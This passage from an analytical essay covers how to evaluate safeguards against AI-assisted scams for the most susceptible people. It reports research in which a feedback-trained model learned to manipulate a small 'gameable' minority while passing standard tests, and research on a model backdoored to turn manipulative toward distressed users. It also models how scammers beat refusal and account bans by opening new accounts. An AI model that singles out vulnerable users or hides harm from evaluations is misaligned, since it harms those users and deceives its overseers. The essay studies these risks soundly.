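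A smaller experiment, *When LLMs Manipulate* (Asif, Rosales Laguan and colleagues, 2026), has the same limitation. It recruited 120 people, all of whom had used AI chatbots before, through academic mailing lists and professional online communities. Its main results compare kinds of manipulation rather than kinds of people, and messages that invoked an authority had the strongest effect.

### When the model picks the victim

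An AI system can also learn to treat susceptible users differently without anyone intending it. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, had a small Meta model answer simulated users, trained it on their thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings, and repeated the process.

In one setting, users asked for therapeutic advice, for example about a temptation to take drugs. The researchers made 2% of them "gameable", meaning that these users rewarded the model for encouraging harmful behaviour. Their descriptions hinted that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. The model learned to encourage them while still giving everyone else sensible advice. It singled them out even when the descriptions didn't mention gullibility, so it could pick up on other differences.

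If such a model mistreated every gameable user and nobody else, it would still behave well in 98% of conversations in a test on random users. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language showed no difference from the original model. Mixing safety examples into training barely reduced the harm but improved test scores. Removing conversations that another model judged harmful worked better in some settings. But in a travel-booking setting, the model stopped lying about failed bookings and learned to talk users out of booking instead.

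The experiment shows that such targeting can emerge, but not how often it does. The researchers deliberately included users who reward harm, and all the models were small by today's standards.

Several later findings suggest that the incentive is real. According to OpenAI's *expanding on sycophancy*, the company added thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a training signal for an April 2025 update to ChatGPT. The update made ChatGPT excessively agreeable. Willison (2025) quotes the company's view that the combined changes had weakened the main training signal. OpenAI had tested models on small groups of users and judged the models by aggregate measures, which could easily miss harm to a few people. There is no evidence that the model singled out susceptible users.

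Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for related problems in 1.5 million real conversations with Claude. In about one in 300, or roughly 5,000, the user showed signs of severe vulnerability. Fewer than one in 1,000 had severe potential to distort the user's view of reality, but the potential for this and similar harms generally rose with vulnerability. This doesn't show that Claude targeted vulnerable users, who may simply raise riskier subjects. In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for harm got a thumbs-up more often than usual. These ratings suggest that real users sometimes reward answers that are bad for them, as the 2% did in the experiment.

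Other researchers are working on detection. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tests an auditing method on a model trained to turn romantic and manipulative when a user reveals acute emotional distress. The method finds the kind of input that sets off a hidden behaviour, but not the exact trigger.

Simulated users suit this problem because the test examines the AI system's behavior, not a person's. An evaluator can send the same request from two simulated users who differ only in, say, how lonely they seem, and compare the answers. The simulated users only have to show the cues that the model responds to, not react as humans would, although the evaluator may not guess what those cues are.

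### Consent, deception and debriefing

People respond differently to a scam message when they know it is fake, so the most realistic tests require deception. The ethics board for the week-long chat experiment by Gressel and colleagues approved it on four conditions: the risk was no greater than in everyday online messaging, telling participants beforehand would have defeated the purpose, no honest alternative was feasible, and participants would get an immediate explanation and the option to delete their data.

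The researchers also screened out people in severe distress, monitored the chats for alarming words and had a person review the chats twice a day. They limited the experiment to a week partly to prevent emotional attachment. These precautions are hard to fault, but they exclude some of the people romance-baiting scammers most want to reach, since insiders said that scammers look for loneliness and eagerness for connection. A test safe enough to run will therefore tend to underestimate how susceptible the worst-affected people are.

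The ban on real harm also limits what researchers can measure. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) uses a change in belief as a stand-in for the harm manipulation does, and other studies use a click, the installation of a harmless app or a small part of a participant's bonus. Nobody knows how many people who take one of these steps would lose their savings, and the share probably differs for each step. The 11% who clicked on Heiding and Lermen's emails, the 12% who gave personal information to the fake agency and the 46% who installed an app for an AI friend aren't comparable measures of susceptibility.

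Studies also differ in what people agree to. Heiding and Lermen's volunteers consented to a study on emails. Pehlivanoglu and colleagues' participants consented to a study about how well they "understand themselves and others". They learned the truth at the end and could then withdraw their data, but nobody did. Yu and colleagues asked for no consent beyond what participants had given for the study of ageing. They planned to hold a discussion and a talk on fraud afterwards, but the pandemic interrupted these sessions, which were still unfinished when the results were published almost two years later. Some participants may have gone on worrying about their benefits in the meantime.

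People with dementia are the hardest group to represent without harm. Leaving them out hides how susceptible they are, but they may be unable to give meaningful consent to being deceived, and they may remember an alarming simulated call but not the explanation that it was a test. Researchers could ask a relative or guardian for permission, but the people scammers reach most easily may have nobody close to them.

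Akbulut and colleagues required participants to pass a quiz after the debriefing, which at least checks that they understood what was false. Some of Heiding and Lermen's volunteers said they were glad to have learned something. But training barely helped in the hospital phishing study, so what participants learn is probably not valuable enough to them to justify much deception on its own.

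## Do several safeguards in a row protect the people most at risk?

A susceptible person can't fall for a message that never arrives, and a bank may still stop the payment if the message gets through. A scam that relies on an AI system may have to get past six layers of protection:

| Layer | What it checks | Which scams are hard to stop |
|---|---|---|
| Model refusal | The request | Those built from innocent-sounding requests |
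| Output filter | The answer | Those with friendly text that doesn't mention money |
| Account monitoring | All requests from one account | Those that need few requests or use many accounts |
| Message filter | The message and its sender | Those that take place in private chats |
| The person's own doubt | The story | Those that reach someone who is trusting, frightened or in a hurry |
| The bank's checks | The payment and the customer's answers | Those with small payments or a customer who hides the reason |

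A scammer who writes the messages unaided skips the first three.

Suppose each layer misses 1% of scams. Multiplying the rates gives a combined miss rate of one scam in 10,000 for two layers and one in a trillion for all six. That calculation is correct only if a scam that gets past one layer is no more likely than any other to get past the next.

### When the same scams are hard for every layer

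Software engineers once hoped for a similar benefit from having separate teams write the same program, so that correct versions could outvote a faulty one. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed that even if the teams work independently, their programs fail together more often than you would expect from multiplying their individual failure rates, because some inputs are harder than others and many programmers make mistakes on the hard ones.

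The same reasoning applies to scams. Write m for the probability that a layer misses a particular scam aimed at a particular person, and suppose that m is the same for both layers. If they work independently on that case, both miss it with probability m². The joint miss rate is the average of m² over all cases. Since the variance of m is the average of m² minus the square of the average of m,

joint miss rate = mean² + variance

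Multiplying the average miss rates gives only the first term, so it is correct only if the variance is zero, meaning that all cases are equally hard.

Suppose 1% of scams are hard to catch, and each layer misses a hard scam with probability 0.9 and any other scam with probability 0.001. Each layer's average miss rate is 0.01 × 0.9 + 0.99 × 0.001, or about 1%. Both layers miss 0.01 × 0.9² + 0.99 × 0.001², or 0.81% of scams, which is 81 times the 0.01% estimate from multiplying their average miss rates. If the first layer misses a scam, the scam is probably a hard one, so the second layer misses it 81% of the time instead of 1%.

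| Number of layers | Scams missed by all, from multiplication | Scams actually missed by all |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 |
| 2 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 123 |
| 3 | 1 in a million | 1 in 137 |
| 6 | 1 in a trillion | 1 in 188 |

Six layers stop 99.5% of all scams but only 47% of those that are hard to stop. If those scams are hard to stop because of who receives them, the people most at risk get far less protection than the overall rate of 99.5%.

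### Layers with different blind spots

Layers don't have to find the same cases hard. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the model to programs that teams develop with deliberately different methods. For two layers A and B, the formula becomes

joint miss rate = mean of A × mean of B + covariance

If the cases that are hard for A tend to be easy for B, the covariance is negative and the two layers together miss fewer cases than independent layers would. Suppose A and B each have a 1% blind spot, as before, but the blind spots don't overlap. The joint miss rate is 0.0019%, about a fifth of the 0.01% expected from multiplying their individual miss rates. If they share a tenth of their blind spots, the joint rate rises to 0.08%, eight times the expected rate.

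A second filter with a high miss rate can therefore be more useful than one with a low miss rate. A filter that misses half of all scams at random, whatever their difficulty, would cut the joint miss rate to 0.5%. A filter with a 1% miss rate and the same blind spot as the first would cut it only to 0.81%. But if the second method is different and much worse, the pair can do worse than two versions made with the better method, as Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001) point out in *Modelling software design diversity*.

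In one experiment, 27 separately written programs ran on a million test cases and failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Still, groups of three that decided by majority vote were on average about ten times as reliable as single programs, although some groups were less reliable than some single programs. Extra layers therefore usually help, but evaluators have to measure how much. This is fairly easy for two scam filters. In the example with a shared blind spot, both filters would miss about eight of 1,000 test scams, compared with an expected 0.1 if their failures were independent.

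It is much harder to include the person and the bank in such a test. They check different things from an AI company's filters, which should help, but romance scams can be hard for all of them to catch. A model has little reason to refuse to write friendly small talk, Llama Guard 3 detected none of the romance-baiting dialogues in Gressel and colleagues' test, and the victim trusts the sender.

The bank's safeguards may then fail for related reasons. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which supervises British banks, explains in *Combating romance fraud* that scammers often ask for small payments first. These look like ordinary spending, and once a bank considers the recipient trustworthy, it is less likely to flag later payments. The FCA also examined 60 confirmed romance frauds at six firms, according to Hogan Lovells' *UK FCA publishes findings from romance fraud multifirm review*. In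 42% of these cases, the victims didn't tell the bank the real purpose of the payment when it asked, as TechRepublic reports in *UK Banks Pressed to Act as Romance Scams Cost Victims £100m*. One victim made 403 payments in a year, totalling £72,000, without the bank noticing the pattern.

The FCA looked only at frauds that had succeeded, so its review can't show how often banks stop fraud. But it does show how one safeguard's failure can cause the next to fail, since someone who believes the scammer may also help deceive the bank.

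### The race between success and detection

So far, more attempts have only helped the attacker. But each attempt also carries a risk of detection. Suppose a scammer asks an AI system for a letter again and again. Each request succeeds with probability p and, independently, leads the company to close the account with probability d. A request ends the race if it brings success, detection or both, which has probability p + d − pd. If both happen at once, the scammer already has the letter, so that counts as a success. Therefore:

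chance that success comes first = p / (p + d − pd)

If the model refuses 99.9% of requests and each request has a 1% risk of detection, the scammer gets the letter before losing the account only about 9% of the time. At a refusal rate of 99%, the figure is 50%. Without monitoring, a patient scammer would eventually get the letter at either refusal rate, so monitoring makes a high refusal rate much more valuable.

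A scammer can undo most of this benefit by opening new accounts. With 25 accounts, used one after another, the scammer has about a 91% chance of getting the letter. Getting it takes 11 accounts on average. If each account costs $10 in fees and effort, the letter costs about $110, a small sum for a text that can be sent to 50,000 people. Making accounts harder to replace can therefore matter as much as closing them.

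Delays in closing accounts also help the scammer. If the scammer can make 100 more requests after the first alarm before the account is closed, the chance of success with one account doubles from 9% to 18%. Refusal and monitoring can also miss the same requests. If innocent-sounding requests succeed 1% of the time and raise the alarm only 0.1% of the time, a single account gives the scammer a 91% chance of success.

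A scammer who keeps messaging one person from the same number is also racing against detection, because the phone company will block the number as soon as it learns of the scam. If each message has a 1% chance of getting the number blocked, an ordinary person from the invented population, with a susceptibility of 0.1%, falls for the scam before the number is blocked about 9% of the time. For a susceptible person, who falls for one message in five, the figure is 96%. Detection that depends on many failed attempts gives the least protection to people who fall for the first few.

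Reporting works better against mass mailings. Suppose that one recipient in 1,000 reports the message, three in 1,000 fall for it, and the first report stops the campaign. A scammer who writes to people one at a time reaches about 1,000 of them and can expect three victims, compared with 150 if all 50,000 messages get through. However, a scammer who sends all the messages at once may finish before anyone reports one.

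Many fraud victims never report it. In a survey described in the Central Bank of Ireland's *New Central Bank research reveals one in three Irish adults have experienced* (2026), 35% of adults had experienced fraud or a scam, and 38% of those affected never reported it. *Modeling Behavioral Signals in Job Scams* (2026) found that formal reports of job scams were extremely rare.

### What AI companies say about bans

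Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) states that the company banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, up from 1.45 million in the previous six months, according to the January edition. The eightfold rise could reflect more misuse, better detection or more people opening new accounts after a ban, since someone who loses 25 accounts adds 25 to the total. The figures cover every kind of violation, so the number of scammers banned is unknown.

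Users appealed 398,000 bans in the first half of 2026, and Anthropic reversed 42,000 of them. That is about 11% of appeals but only 0.4% of bans. The true share of mistaken bans may be higher, because some people who lose an account by mistake probably open another one or leave instead of appealing.

OpenAI publishes case studies instead. In *Scam operations* (2025), it reports that within three months it closed the accounts of scam networks that probably came from Cambodia, Myanmar and Nigeria. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) describes another Cambodian network, which ran investment, romance and gambling scams and also impersonated the police. By the time a tip from WhatsApp started the investigation, the scammers may have been in contact with hundreds of people, and their chats mentioned victims who had lost thousands of dollars. OpenAI closed the accounts, passed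 information to other companies and the authorities, and took steps to make it harder for the scammers to return.

The WhatsApp tip shows that one safeguard can make another more effective, because a company that sees the scam messages can help identify the accounts that wrote them. But the case studies cover only the networks that OpenAI caught, and give no figure for the share of scammers those represent. Losing an AI account also doesn't end a scammer's chats with victims. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that some attackers use several AI models, so they may be able to switch to another.

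According to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Bans Accounts Tied To China, Russia, North Korea*, OpenAI estimates that people use ChatGPT to identify scams up to three times as often as to run them. This is encouraging, but the estimate counts uses, not the people affected, and one scam letter can reach far more people than one request for advice can protect.

### Warnings and delays at the bank

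The best trial of bank warnings, *Preventing Payments Fraud in the FinTech Era* (Akesson, Gathergood and Quispe-Torreblanca, 2023), used a simulated banking app. British adults considered three payments: a bill for a new kitchen, a laptop from an online seller and a tax demand. One was fraudulent, and participants earned more for making the genuine payments and avoiding the fraudulent one. The researchers randomly assigned them to different versions of the app, and 8,958 people completed all three tasks.

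Among people using an ordinary app with typical warnings, 22% made the fraudulent payment. Extra warnings that stressed the possible loss cut this by about a fifth, but the effect faded when the fraudulent payment came third, perhaps because people had stopped paying attention. Prominent buttons for cancelling or postponing a payment worked better, lowering the rate by 12 percentage points. The most effective version combined these buttons with warnings that appeared mainly on suspicious payments, and only 4% of its users made the fraudulent payment.

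It also reduced the share of genuine payments that people completed from 57% to 50%. Whether this is acceptable depends on what share of the payments that trigger a warning are fraudulent. If that share were 1% and the trial's results held, the new design would prevent 18 frauds and stop or postpone about 690 genuine payments for every 10,000 payments that trigger a warning. The researchers think the trial overstates the drop in genuine payments, because they had told participants that some payments might not be legitimate.

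The buttons had their largest effect on people aged 55 and over, whose fraudulent payments fell by about 16 points. So at least one group that banks often worry about benefited more than average. But each participant faced only one fraud, so the trial can't show whether the remaining 4% were unlucky once or would fall for almost any fraud. No participant had spent weeks getting to know the scammer, so the results may not apply to romance scams.

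A chance to postpone seems particularly well suited to scams that rush people. In *Modeling Behavioral Signals in Job Scams*, urgency was the cue most strongly associated with paying, especially among financially vulnerable people. That study relied on self-reports and didn't test a delay.

Evidence from real banks is weaker. Axiom Economics' *Using Behavioural Economics to Understand and Prevent Authorised Push Payments Fraud* (2025), a report for the UK's payments regulator, notes that relatively little research has tested whether such measures work outside experiments. NAB's *Scam warnings drive almost $50million in abandoned payments* gives the Australian bank's own figure, which may include genuine payments that customers abandoned after a warning.

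Since October 2024, British banks have had to reimburse many customers whom scammers trick into transferring money. This gives banks a stronger reason to stop such payments. Frontier Economics' *Payment scam policies reduce fraud and improve consumer protection* estimates that losses then fell by about 21%, or £73 million a year. Ramsey's *How scam refund rules are reducing fraud* reports nearly 35,000 fewer scams a year. Because the rule applied to the whole country at once, its effect is harder to separate from other changes than it would be in a randomised trial. Reimbursement can also help people whom every other safeguard has failed, if they report the loss.

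### An adviser that people may ignore

Another possible layer is an AI adviser that supports a person's doubts. *Anticipate, Simulate, Reason (ASR)* (Tan, See and Kok, 2025) describes one that follows a chat, estimates how likely it is to be a scam and predicts what a scammer would write next. If the predictions keep coming true, the user should become suspicious.

The researchers showed 78 volunteers eight written chats, four of which were scams. The 36 people without the adviser missed 12% of the scams, and the 42 with it missed 3%. Almost all of the difference came from a fake job offer, which 64% recognised without the adviser and 95% with it. After adjusting for age, education and other differences between the groups, the gain was about 23 percentage points. A second version, which explained why a chat was or wasn't a scam, didn't improve accuracy.

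These results are for a perfect adviser. The researchers wrote the first version's scores and predictions themselves, knowing which chats were scams. A real adviser would make mistakes, and users might trust it too much or stop listening after a few false alarms.

Tan and colleagues also report a "troubling paradox" in which the people who most needed the adviser seemed to value it least. People under 25 were about 22 points worse than those aged 25 to 44 at recognising the fake job offer, but were over 80 points less likely to find the adviser's predictions helpful for it.

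However, the paper's standard errors imply that only one person under 25 was in the group with the adviser. This person recognised the fake job offer and found the predictions unhelpful. The other young participants were in the group without the adviser, so they couldn't rate it. The paradox therefore rests on one volunteer's opinion, and the study gives almost no evidence of how young people in general would react.

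The possibility is still worth testing, because it could greatly reduce the benefit of any voluntary safeguard. Suppose an adviser prevents 90% of the scams that would otherwise succeed against its users. In the invented population, 90% of ordinary people use it, but only 10% of susceptible people do. Overall, 89% of people use the adviser, so multiplying the two rates gives an estimate of 80% of scams prevented. The actual figure is 33%, because two thirds of the scams that would succeed without the adviser are against susceptible people, most of whom don't use it.

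## Should the standard be set by the most susceptible person?

If most susceptible people ignore a voluntary adviser, it can prevent many scams and still leave them with almost no protection. Whether it is then a good safeguard depends partly on whose protection matters most. One view is that evaluators should judge every safeguard by how well it protects the most susceptible person. The argument for this view has four premises:

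1. Scammers seek out susceptible people.
2. Susceptible people lose the most.
3. They are the least able to protect themselves.
4. Safeguards should above all protect people who can't protect themselves.

The evidence that scammers seek out susceptible people is strongest for the period after first contact, when romance-baiting teams drop anyone who keeps expressing doubts. Most scam websites aren't aimed at a narrow group. The claim that susceptible people lose the most fits the mail-fraud records, although some chronic victims may have received more letters. Gallup's survey doesn't show whether the largest losses fell on people who are usually easy to deceive.

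The claim that susceptible people can't protect themselves is partly true by definition, because their own doubts often fail. The experiment with the fake government agency showed that it is also true in practice for many people with dementia.

If scammers seek out susceptible people and those people lose more, a measure of total losses already reflects both facts. When losses are unequal in the invented population, the susceptible 1% suffer about 95% of the expected losses from random messages ($10 of the $10.50 per message). An evaluator who added up the money would focus closely on them without needing a special moral principle.

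The moral premise matters when reducing total losses conflicts with protecting susceptible people. Suppose a bank can afford only one of two warnings. One would save 300 ordinary people $500 each, or $150,000. The other would save 20 susceptible people $5,000 each, or $100,000. The first warning saves more money, but the second is better if a dollar lost by a susceptible person matters more than 1.5 times as much as a dollar lost by anyone else. It might, because $5,000 may be most of someone's savings, and because a person who can't recognise a scam has little chance to avoid it.

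A bank that considered only the most susceptible person would choose the second warning even if the first saved three million people. The moral premise is a good reason to give susceptible people extra weight, but not to ignore everyone else.

### A maximum that keeps rising

The susceptibility of the most susceptible person also depends on the size of the population. Suppose susceptibility follows the beta distribution with α = 1 and β = 333, which has a mean of about 0.3%. In a town of 10,000 people, about one person will have a susceptibility above 2.7%. In a city of a million, about one will be above 4.1%, and in a country of 100 million, about one will be above 5.4%. The same safeguard would get a worse score in a larger country, although it protects each person equally well.

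A large population probably includes somebody who would send money to anyone who asked. To protect that person by refusal alone, an AI system would have to refuse to write any request for money, including a charity appeal. A rule that no attacker may succeed against the AI system itself would be equally impossible to meet, since the AI Security Institute found a universal jailbreak in every system it examined.

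This is a decisive objection to using the maximum, but evaluators can instead use the average susceptibility of a fixed share of the most susceptible people. For the most susceptible 1%, that average is about 1.7% in the town, the city and the country. Testing more people makes the estimate more precise without pushing it up.

### The cost of refusing more

Fraud educators and banks that train their staff need sample scam messages. Suppose a developer receives 10,000 requests for such messages, of which 100 come from scammers. Its model refuses 90% of the scammers' requests and 2% of the others. A stricter version would refuse 99% and 10%, respectively. It would refuse nine more requests from scammers and 792 more from legitimate users, or 88 more legitimate requests for each additional scammer's request.

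A scammer can ask again after each of those nine refusals. The stricter version raises the average number of requests needed from 10 to 100, which a program can send in minutes. Without account monitoring, it might prevent no scams and still turn away hundreds of educators. The stricter version would clearly be worth that inconvenience if each refusal kept a letter from reaching 50,000 people.

In the fraud evaluation, the models gave more usable answers to innocent-sounding requests. These requests are also hard to tell from legitimate ones, so a developer that refuses them will turn away many people with honest reasons.

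Recent data cover only parts of this burden on legitimate users. *RefusalBench* shows that refusing biology requests more often isn't the same as refusing the right ones, and Anthropic reversed about 230 bans a day on appeal. Neither result shows how often models refuse fraud educators, which the developer in the example would need to know.

Refusing too often can also hurt susceptible people. A filter that blocked every text resembling a scam would also block a worried person who pasted in a suspicious message to ask whether it was real.

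These drawbacks are a reason not to rely on refusal, but developers can still give priority to susceptible people. A developer can send an educator an example with a note on each warning sign, although a scammer could delete the notes. Refusal also achieves less when scammers can switch to a model with weaker safeguards. A message filter or a bank's delay on payments can work no matter which model wrote the message, and neither requires an AI company to turn educators away.

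### Who counts as vulnerable?

Treating a group as vulnerable can insult its members and restrict their freedom. If a bank delayed every payment by customers over 70, it would mostly inconvenience people who are no easier to deceive than anyone else, since the evidence on age is mixed. The rule also wouldn't protect younger people caught at a bad moment, such as the dentist in the jury duty scam.

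EU consumer law has faced this problem for decades. It normally judges a sales practice by its effect on the average consumer, who is reasonably well informed and careful. The European Parliament and Council's *Unfair Commercial Practices Directive* (2005) makes an exception for practices likely to distort the decisions only of a clearly identifiable group. The group must be particularly vulnerable because of "mental or physical infirmity, age or credulity", and the trader must have been able to foresee the effect. Courts then assess the practice from the perspective of the average member of that group. Ondrejova (2025) concludes that the average-consumer test needs this exception, and that the exception keeps a fair balance with legitimate business.

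The exception works well when most members of the group are susceptible, as small children are to advertising. It offers less protection to a few susceptible people in a mixed group. In the earlier example, fewer than 2% of older people were susceptible. The typical older person would ignore the scam message, so a court judging it from that person's perspective might find it harmless.

Calculating a group's average more precisely wouldn't settle such a case, because under the directive the average-consumer test "is not a statistical test", and judges decide how a typical person would react. They could pick out the right people by defining the group by credulity instead of age, but a trader might then argue that nobody could have identified the group in advance.

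The European Commission's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), a proposal published on 11 November, would replace the directive. According to EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026), the new test would also cover a misfortune or circumstance serious enough to impair a consumer's judgement. A recently widowed person of any age could then count as vulnerable. Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, welcome the recognition that vulnerability can come from personal circumstances. The European Parliament and the Council haven't yet taken positions on the proposal.

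The EU AI Act instead bans AI systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation if they materially distort a person's behaviour in a way that causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. The ban applies even if the distortion is unintended. The European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* give the example of scams that exploit older people's reduced cognitive capacity.

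The guidelines also count only some passing difficulties as a specific situation. Temporary unemployment or heavy debt may qualify, but loneliness doesn't, because anyone can experience it. Yet loneliness is one of the things romance-baiting scammers look for. The Act's separate ban on manipulative and deceptive techniques may cover such cases. Under that ban, authorities normally consider the average member of the targeted group, but may consider a specific individual when the manipulation is highly personalised. This is the closest either law comes to judging a practice by its effect on the most susceptible person. The guidelines are non-binding, as the European Commission's *Commission publishes the Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence (AI) practices* (2025) explains, and the EU's Court of Justice has the final word.

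A safeguard can respond to a situation instead of a type of person. If a bank offers to postpone any customer's first payment to a stranger, it also helps customers who are having a bad week, and it doesn't have to classify anyone as gullible.

Identifying vulnerable people individually would allow more precise protection, but a system that can recognise lonely users to protect them can also exploit them. Similarly, the model trained by Williams and colleagues learned to single out users who rewarded harmful advice. The proposed Digital Fairness Act would ban harmful personalised pricing when a trader knows with reasonable certainty that a consumer is vulnerable, but traders wouldn't have to process additional personal data to find out, according to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog.

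### Packages that adults can open

US law on child-resistant packaging addresses the conflict between protecting one group and burdening another. It requires packages to be significantly difficult for children under five to open, but not difficult for normal adults to use.

Testers give packages to children aged 42 to 51 months, who are probably better at opening them than younger children. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Poison prevention packaging standards* (2015) requires that at least 85% of the children fail to open the package before a demonstration, and that at least 80% still have not opened it after a demonstration and a second try. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Testing procedure for special packaging* (2015) allows five minutes for each try. The test starts with 50 children and adds more, up to 200, if the result is unclear.

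A separate panel of 100 adults aged 50 to 70 tests how hard the package is for adults to use. At least 90 of them must open the package within five minutes, then open and properly close an identical one within one minute.

Until the 1990s, the adults on the panel were 18 to 45 years old. The Consumer Product Safety Commission's *Requirements for the Special Packaging of Household Substances* (1995) explains that the agency replaced them with older people because many adults found the packages so annoying that they left the caps off or moved the contents to other containers. In a survey of about 3,000 consumers, 42% of the 313 people who had left a cap off said they did so because the package was hard to use. In a study of about 2,000 cases of young children swallowing medicines, 18% of the reclosable containers had caps that were loose or off beforehand.

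Making the packages easier for older adults was therefore also a way to protect children. Scam warnings may involve a similar trade-off. If a bank interrupts too many genuine payments with warnings, its customers may learn to click past all of them, including those about actual scams.

The packaging test leaves out children and adults with obvious disabilities. It also excludes adults who fail to open the test package in the first five minutes and then can't open two ordinary containers. The law instead makes an exception for people who can't use child-resistant packages. The Consumer Product Safety Commission's *Special Packaging PPPA FAQs* explain that companies may sell one size of most regulated products in ordinary packaging if they also sell popular sizes in child-resistant packaging. The ordinary package must carry a label saying it is for households without young children.

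### Dividing by ten

Toxicologists who set safe doses usually can't test the most sensitive people, so they add a margin. They often start from the highest dose at which an animal study found no harmful effect. They divide it by ten because people may be more sensitive than animals, and by another ten because some people are more sensitive than others. If the animals tolerated 100 milligrams per kilogram of body weight a day, the result for people would be 1 milligram per kilogram a day.

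The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) calls this result a reference dose. EPA's *GenX Tox Assessment technical factsheet* (2023) defines it as an estimate of the daily dose that people, "including sensitive subgroups", can probably take in over a lifetime without appreciable risk.

Chiu (2020) points out that the factor for human variability doesn't specify what fraction of the population it covers. *Dispelling urban myths about default uncertainty factors in chemical risk assessment* reports one estimate that a factor of ten leaves out 162 people per million. Another estimate starts from a dose that affects 5% of people. At a tenth of that dose, about 2 in 10,000 people would still react for half of the chemicals, and the figure rises to 3 in 1,000 to cover 95% of the chemicals. In a country of 100 million, those rates amount to 20,000 and 300,000 people. The same factor can therefore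 leave very different numbers of people at risk, depending on how much people vary in their response to a chemical.

Other toxicologists start with the share of people they want to protect. According to *Current practice and recommendations for advancing how human variability and susceptibility*, California uses a factor of 30, and protecting 99% of people with 95% confidence requires a factor of about 42. A factor of 42 would lower the safe dose in the example from 1 milligram to 0.24. *Conducting evaluations of evidence that are transparent, timely* recommends a factor of at least 42 unless good data exist for the particular chemical.

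In the standard "99% of people with 95% confidence", the 99% determines what share of people the standard may leave out, and the 95% determines how much risk of error the regulator accepts. The EPA likewise distinguishes variability, which is a real difference between people, from uncertainty, which better data can reduce. A scam test with more participants would estimate more precisely how easily the most susceptible 1% are deceived, but it would not make them any harder to deceive.

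### Choosing a percentile

The four precedents combine three elements to different degrees: a defined group, a stated tolerance and a limit on the burden for everyone else.

| Precedent | Whom it protects | Tolerance | Limit on the burden |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU consumer law | The average member of a foreseeable vulnerable group | No number | Obvious exaggeration in advertising stays legal |
| EU AI Act | People exploited because of age, disability or social or economic situation | Harm that isn't significant | Lawful persuasion stays legal |
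| Child-resistant packaging | Children under five | 15% of tested children before a demonstration, 20% after it | 90% of older adults must succeed |
| Reference dose | The population, including sensitive groups | Usually no number | Not part of the calculation |

Only the packaging rule has all three elements in measurable form, which makes it the best model for a misuse safeguard. But scammers may target the people they can harm most, whereas children don't look for the package that is easiest to open, and nobody aims a contaminant at the 1% of people most sensitive to it. Leaving the most susceptible 1% outside the standard is therefore riskier in fraud than in toxicology. In the invented population, these people make up two thirds of the victims even when scammers write to people at random.

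The choice of percentile can decide the result of a test. In the invented population, the person at the 98th percentile of susceptibility falls for 0.1% of messages, and the person at the 99.5th falls for 20%. A developer that chose the percentile after seeing the results could pick the 98th and report that there was little left for its safeguard to prevent. The average rate among the most susceptible people is less sensitive to the cutoff, but it still varies from 4.1% for the most susceptible 5% to 20% for the most susceptible 1%.

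Data can show the effects of each choice. The best design in Akesson and colleagues' trial of bank warnings would stop or postpone about 38 genuine payments for every fraud it prevented, assuming that 1% of the payments that trigger a warning are fraudulent. Better data could show how much the victims would have lost and how long the other customers had to wait. Two people could agree on all these numbers and still disagree about whether 38 interrupted payments are too many, because one cares more about protecting people from ruin and the other about letting them spend their money without interference.

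Technical language can hide a judgement about how much risk is acceptable. The EPA replaced the terms "acceptable daily intake" and "safety factor" with "reference dose" and "uncertainty factor", which it described as "less value-laden". The new terms make it clearer that the scientists are estimating a dose, but somebody still has to make that judgement.

In the packaging case, the Consumer Product Safety Commission took more than 12 years to make this decision in public. It first proposed a panel of adults aged 60 to 75. Commenters objected that results for people over 70 varied too much, and the final rule set the range at 50 to 70. Others pointed out that a panel of 100 is small. A package that exactly 90% of older adults can use has only about a 58% chance of passing, while one that 95% can use has about a 99% chance. Agency staff designed a more reliable test with up to 400 adults,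 but the commission dropped it after companies complained about the burden. The agency's data showed how well people of different ages could open the packages, but could not determine whether the standard should take into account the difficulties of people over 70.

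## What would a complete evaluation measure and report?

Once a developer or regulator has decided whom a safeguard should protect, an evaluation has to show how well it does so. Five measures serve most of the decisions that follow:

| Measure | Definition | Decision it serves |
|---|---|---|
| Expected victims and losses per period | Deliveries × average susceptibility of the recipients, then × average loss per victim | Which safeguard to pay for |
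| Rate in a named high-risk group | Share of attempts that succeed against, say, people who have paid a scammer before | Whether that group needs its own protection |
| Mean of the worst share | Average susceptibility among the most susceptible 1% or 10% | How much to prepare for better targeting |
| Attempts to first success | Number of attempts that gets through on a stated share of targets | How many attempts to allow before closing an account |
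| Worst result across attack types | Success rate of the most successful type of attack | Which weakness to fix first |

For an AI system, Jones and colleagues add the behaviour frequency, which is the share of requests whose elicitation probability exceeds a chosen threshold. Suppose model A gives a harmful answer half the time to one request in a million and never to the others, while model B has a one in two million chance of giving a harmful answer to any request. Both models have the same average failure rate. With a threshold of 10%, the behaviour frequency is one in a million for model A and zero for model B. A developer can find and block the requests that cause model A's failures, but this wouldn't work for model B because every request is equally likely to get a harmful answer.

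### Who belongs to the worst share?

Evaluators can't identify the most susceptible people by ranking participants on their test results. Suppose 10,000 people each have a 2% chance of being fooled by a message, and each gets one message. About 200 will fall for it. An evaluator who picked the "worst" 100 would pick only from those 200 and report a susceptibility of 100% instead of 2%.

*Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations* (Li, Namkoong and Xia, 2024) addresses this problem for prediction models that make larger errors for some people than for others. Its method uses part of the data to predict how large the model's error will be for each person, based on recorded attributes such as age or medical history. In the rest of the data, it averages the error over the people with the highest predictions, using actual outcomes to correct the predictions. Investors call this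 kind of average the conditional value-at-risk.

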